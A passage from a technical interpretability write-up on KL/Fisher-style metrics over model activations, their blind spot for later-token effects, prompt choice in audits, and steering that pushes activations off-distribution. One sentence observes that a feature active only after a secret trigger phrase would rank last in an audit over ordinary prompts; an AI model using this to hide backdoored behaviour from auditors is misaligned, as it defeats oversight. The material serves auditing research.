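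A metric based on the next token also leaves out effects on later tokens. This doesn't matter at the last layer, where an activation affects only the next token. At earlier layers, the attention mechanism lets the model use the same activation when it computes later tokens. Suppose an activation determines whether the thirtieth word of an answer recommends a safe dose with probability 0.9 or 0.1, but the model begins the answer with "The" either way. Switching between the two causes a divergence of 1.76 nats over the response, but the metric would give this change a length of zero because the next-token distribution stays the same.

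By the chain rule for KL divergence, adding up the metrics for every later token and averaging over sampled continuations corrects this. The solvers described earlier would still work, but sampling would miss rare continuations.

The choice of prompts matters as much here as it does for a Fisher matrix over weights. If an auditor averages the metric over ordinary prompts, a feature that matters only after a secret trigger phrase will rank last. The metric also gives confident refusals little protection, as in fine-tuning.

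Steering can also fail by producing activations unlike any the model normally computes. *Why Steering Works* (2026) reports that stronger steering consistently makes a model more likely to show the target concept but less useful, and attributes most of the lost usefulness to activations leaving the region where the model generates valid text. The Fisher metric at the starting point does not show where that region ends. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) instead learns a metric from data and treats the choice of metric as a modelling decision. A learned metric can reflect which activations normally occur, but unlike the Fisher metric, it depends on the examples used to fit it.
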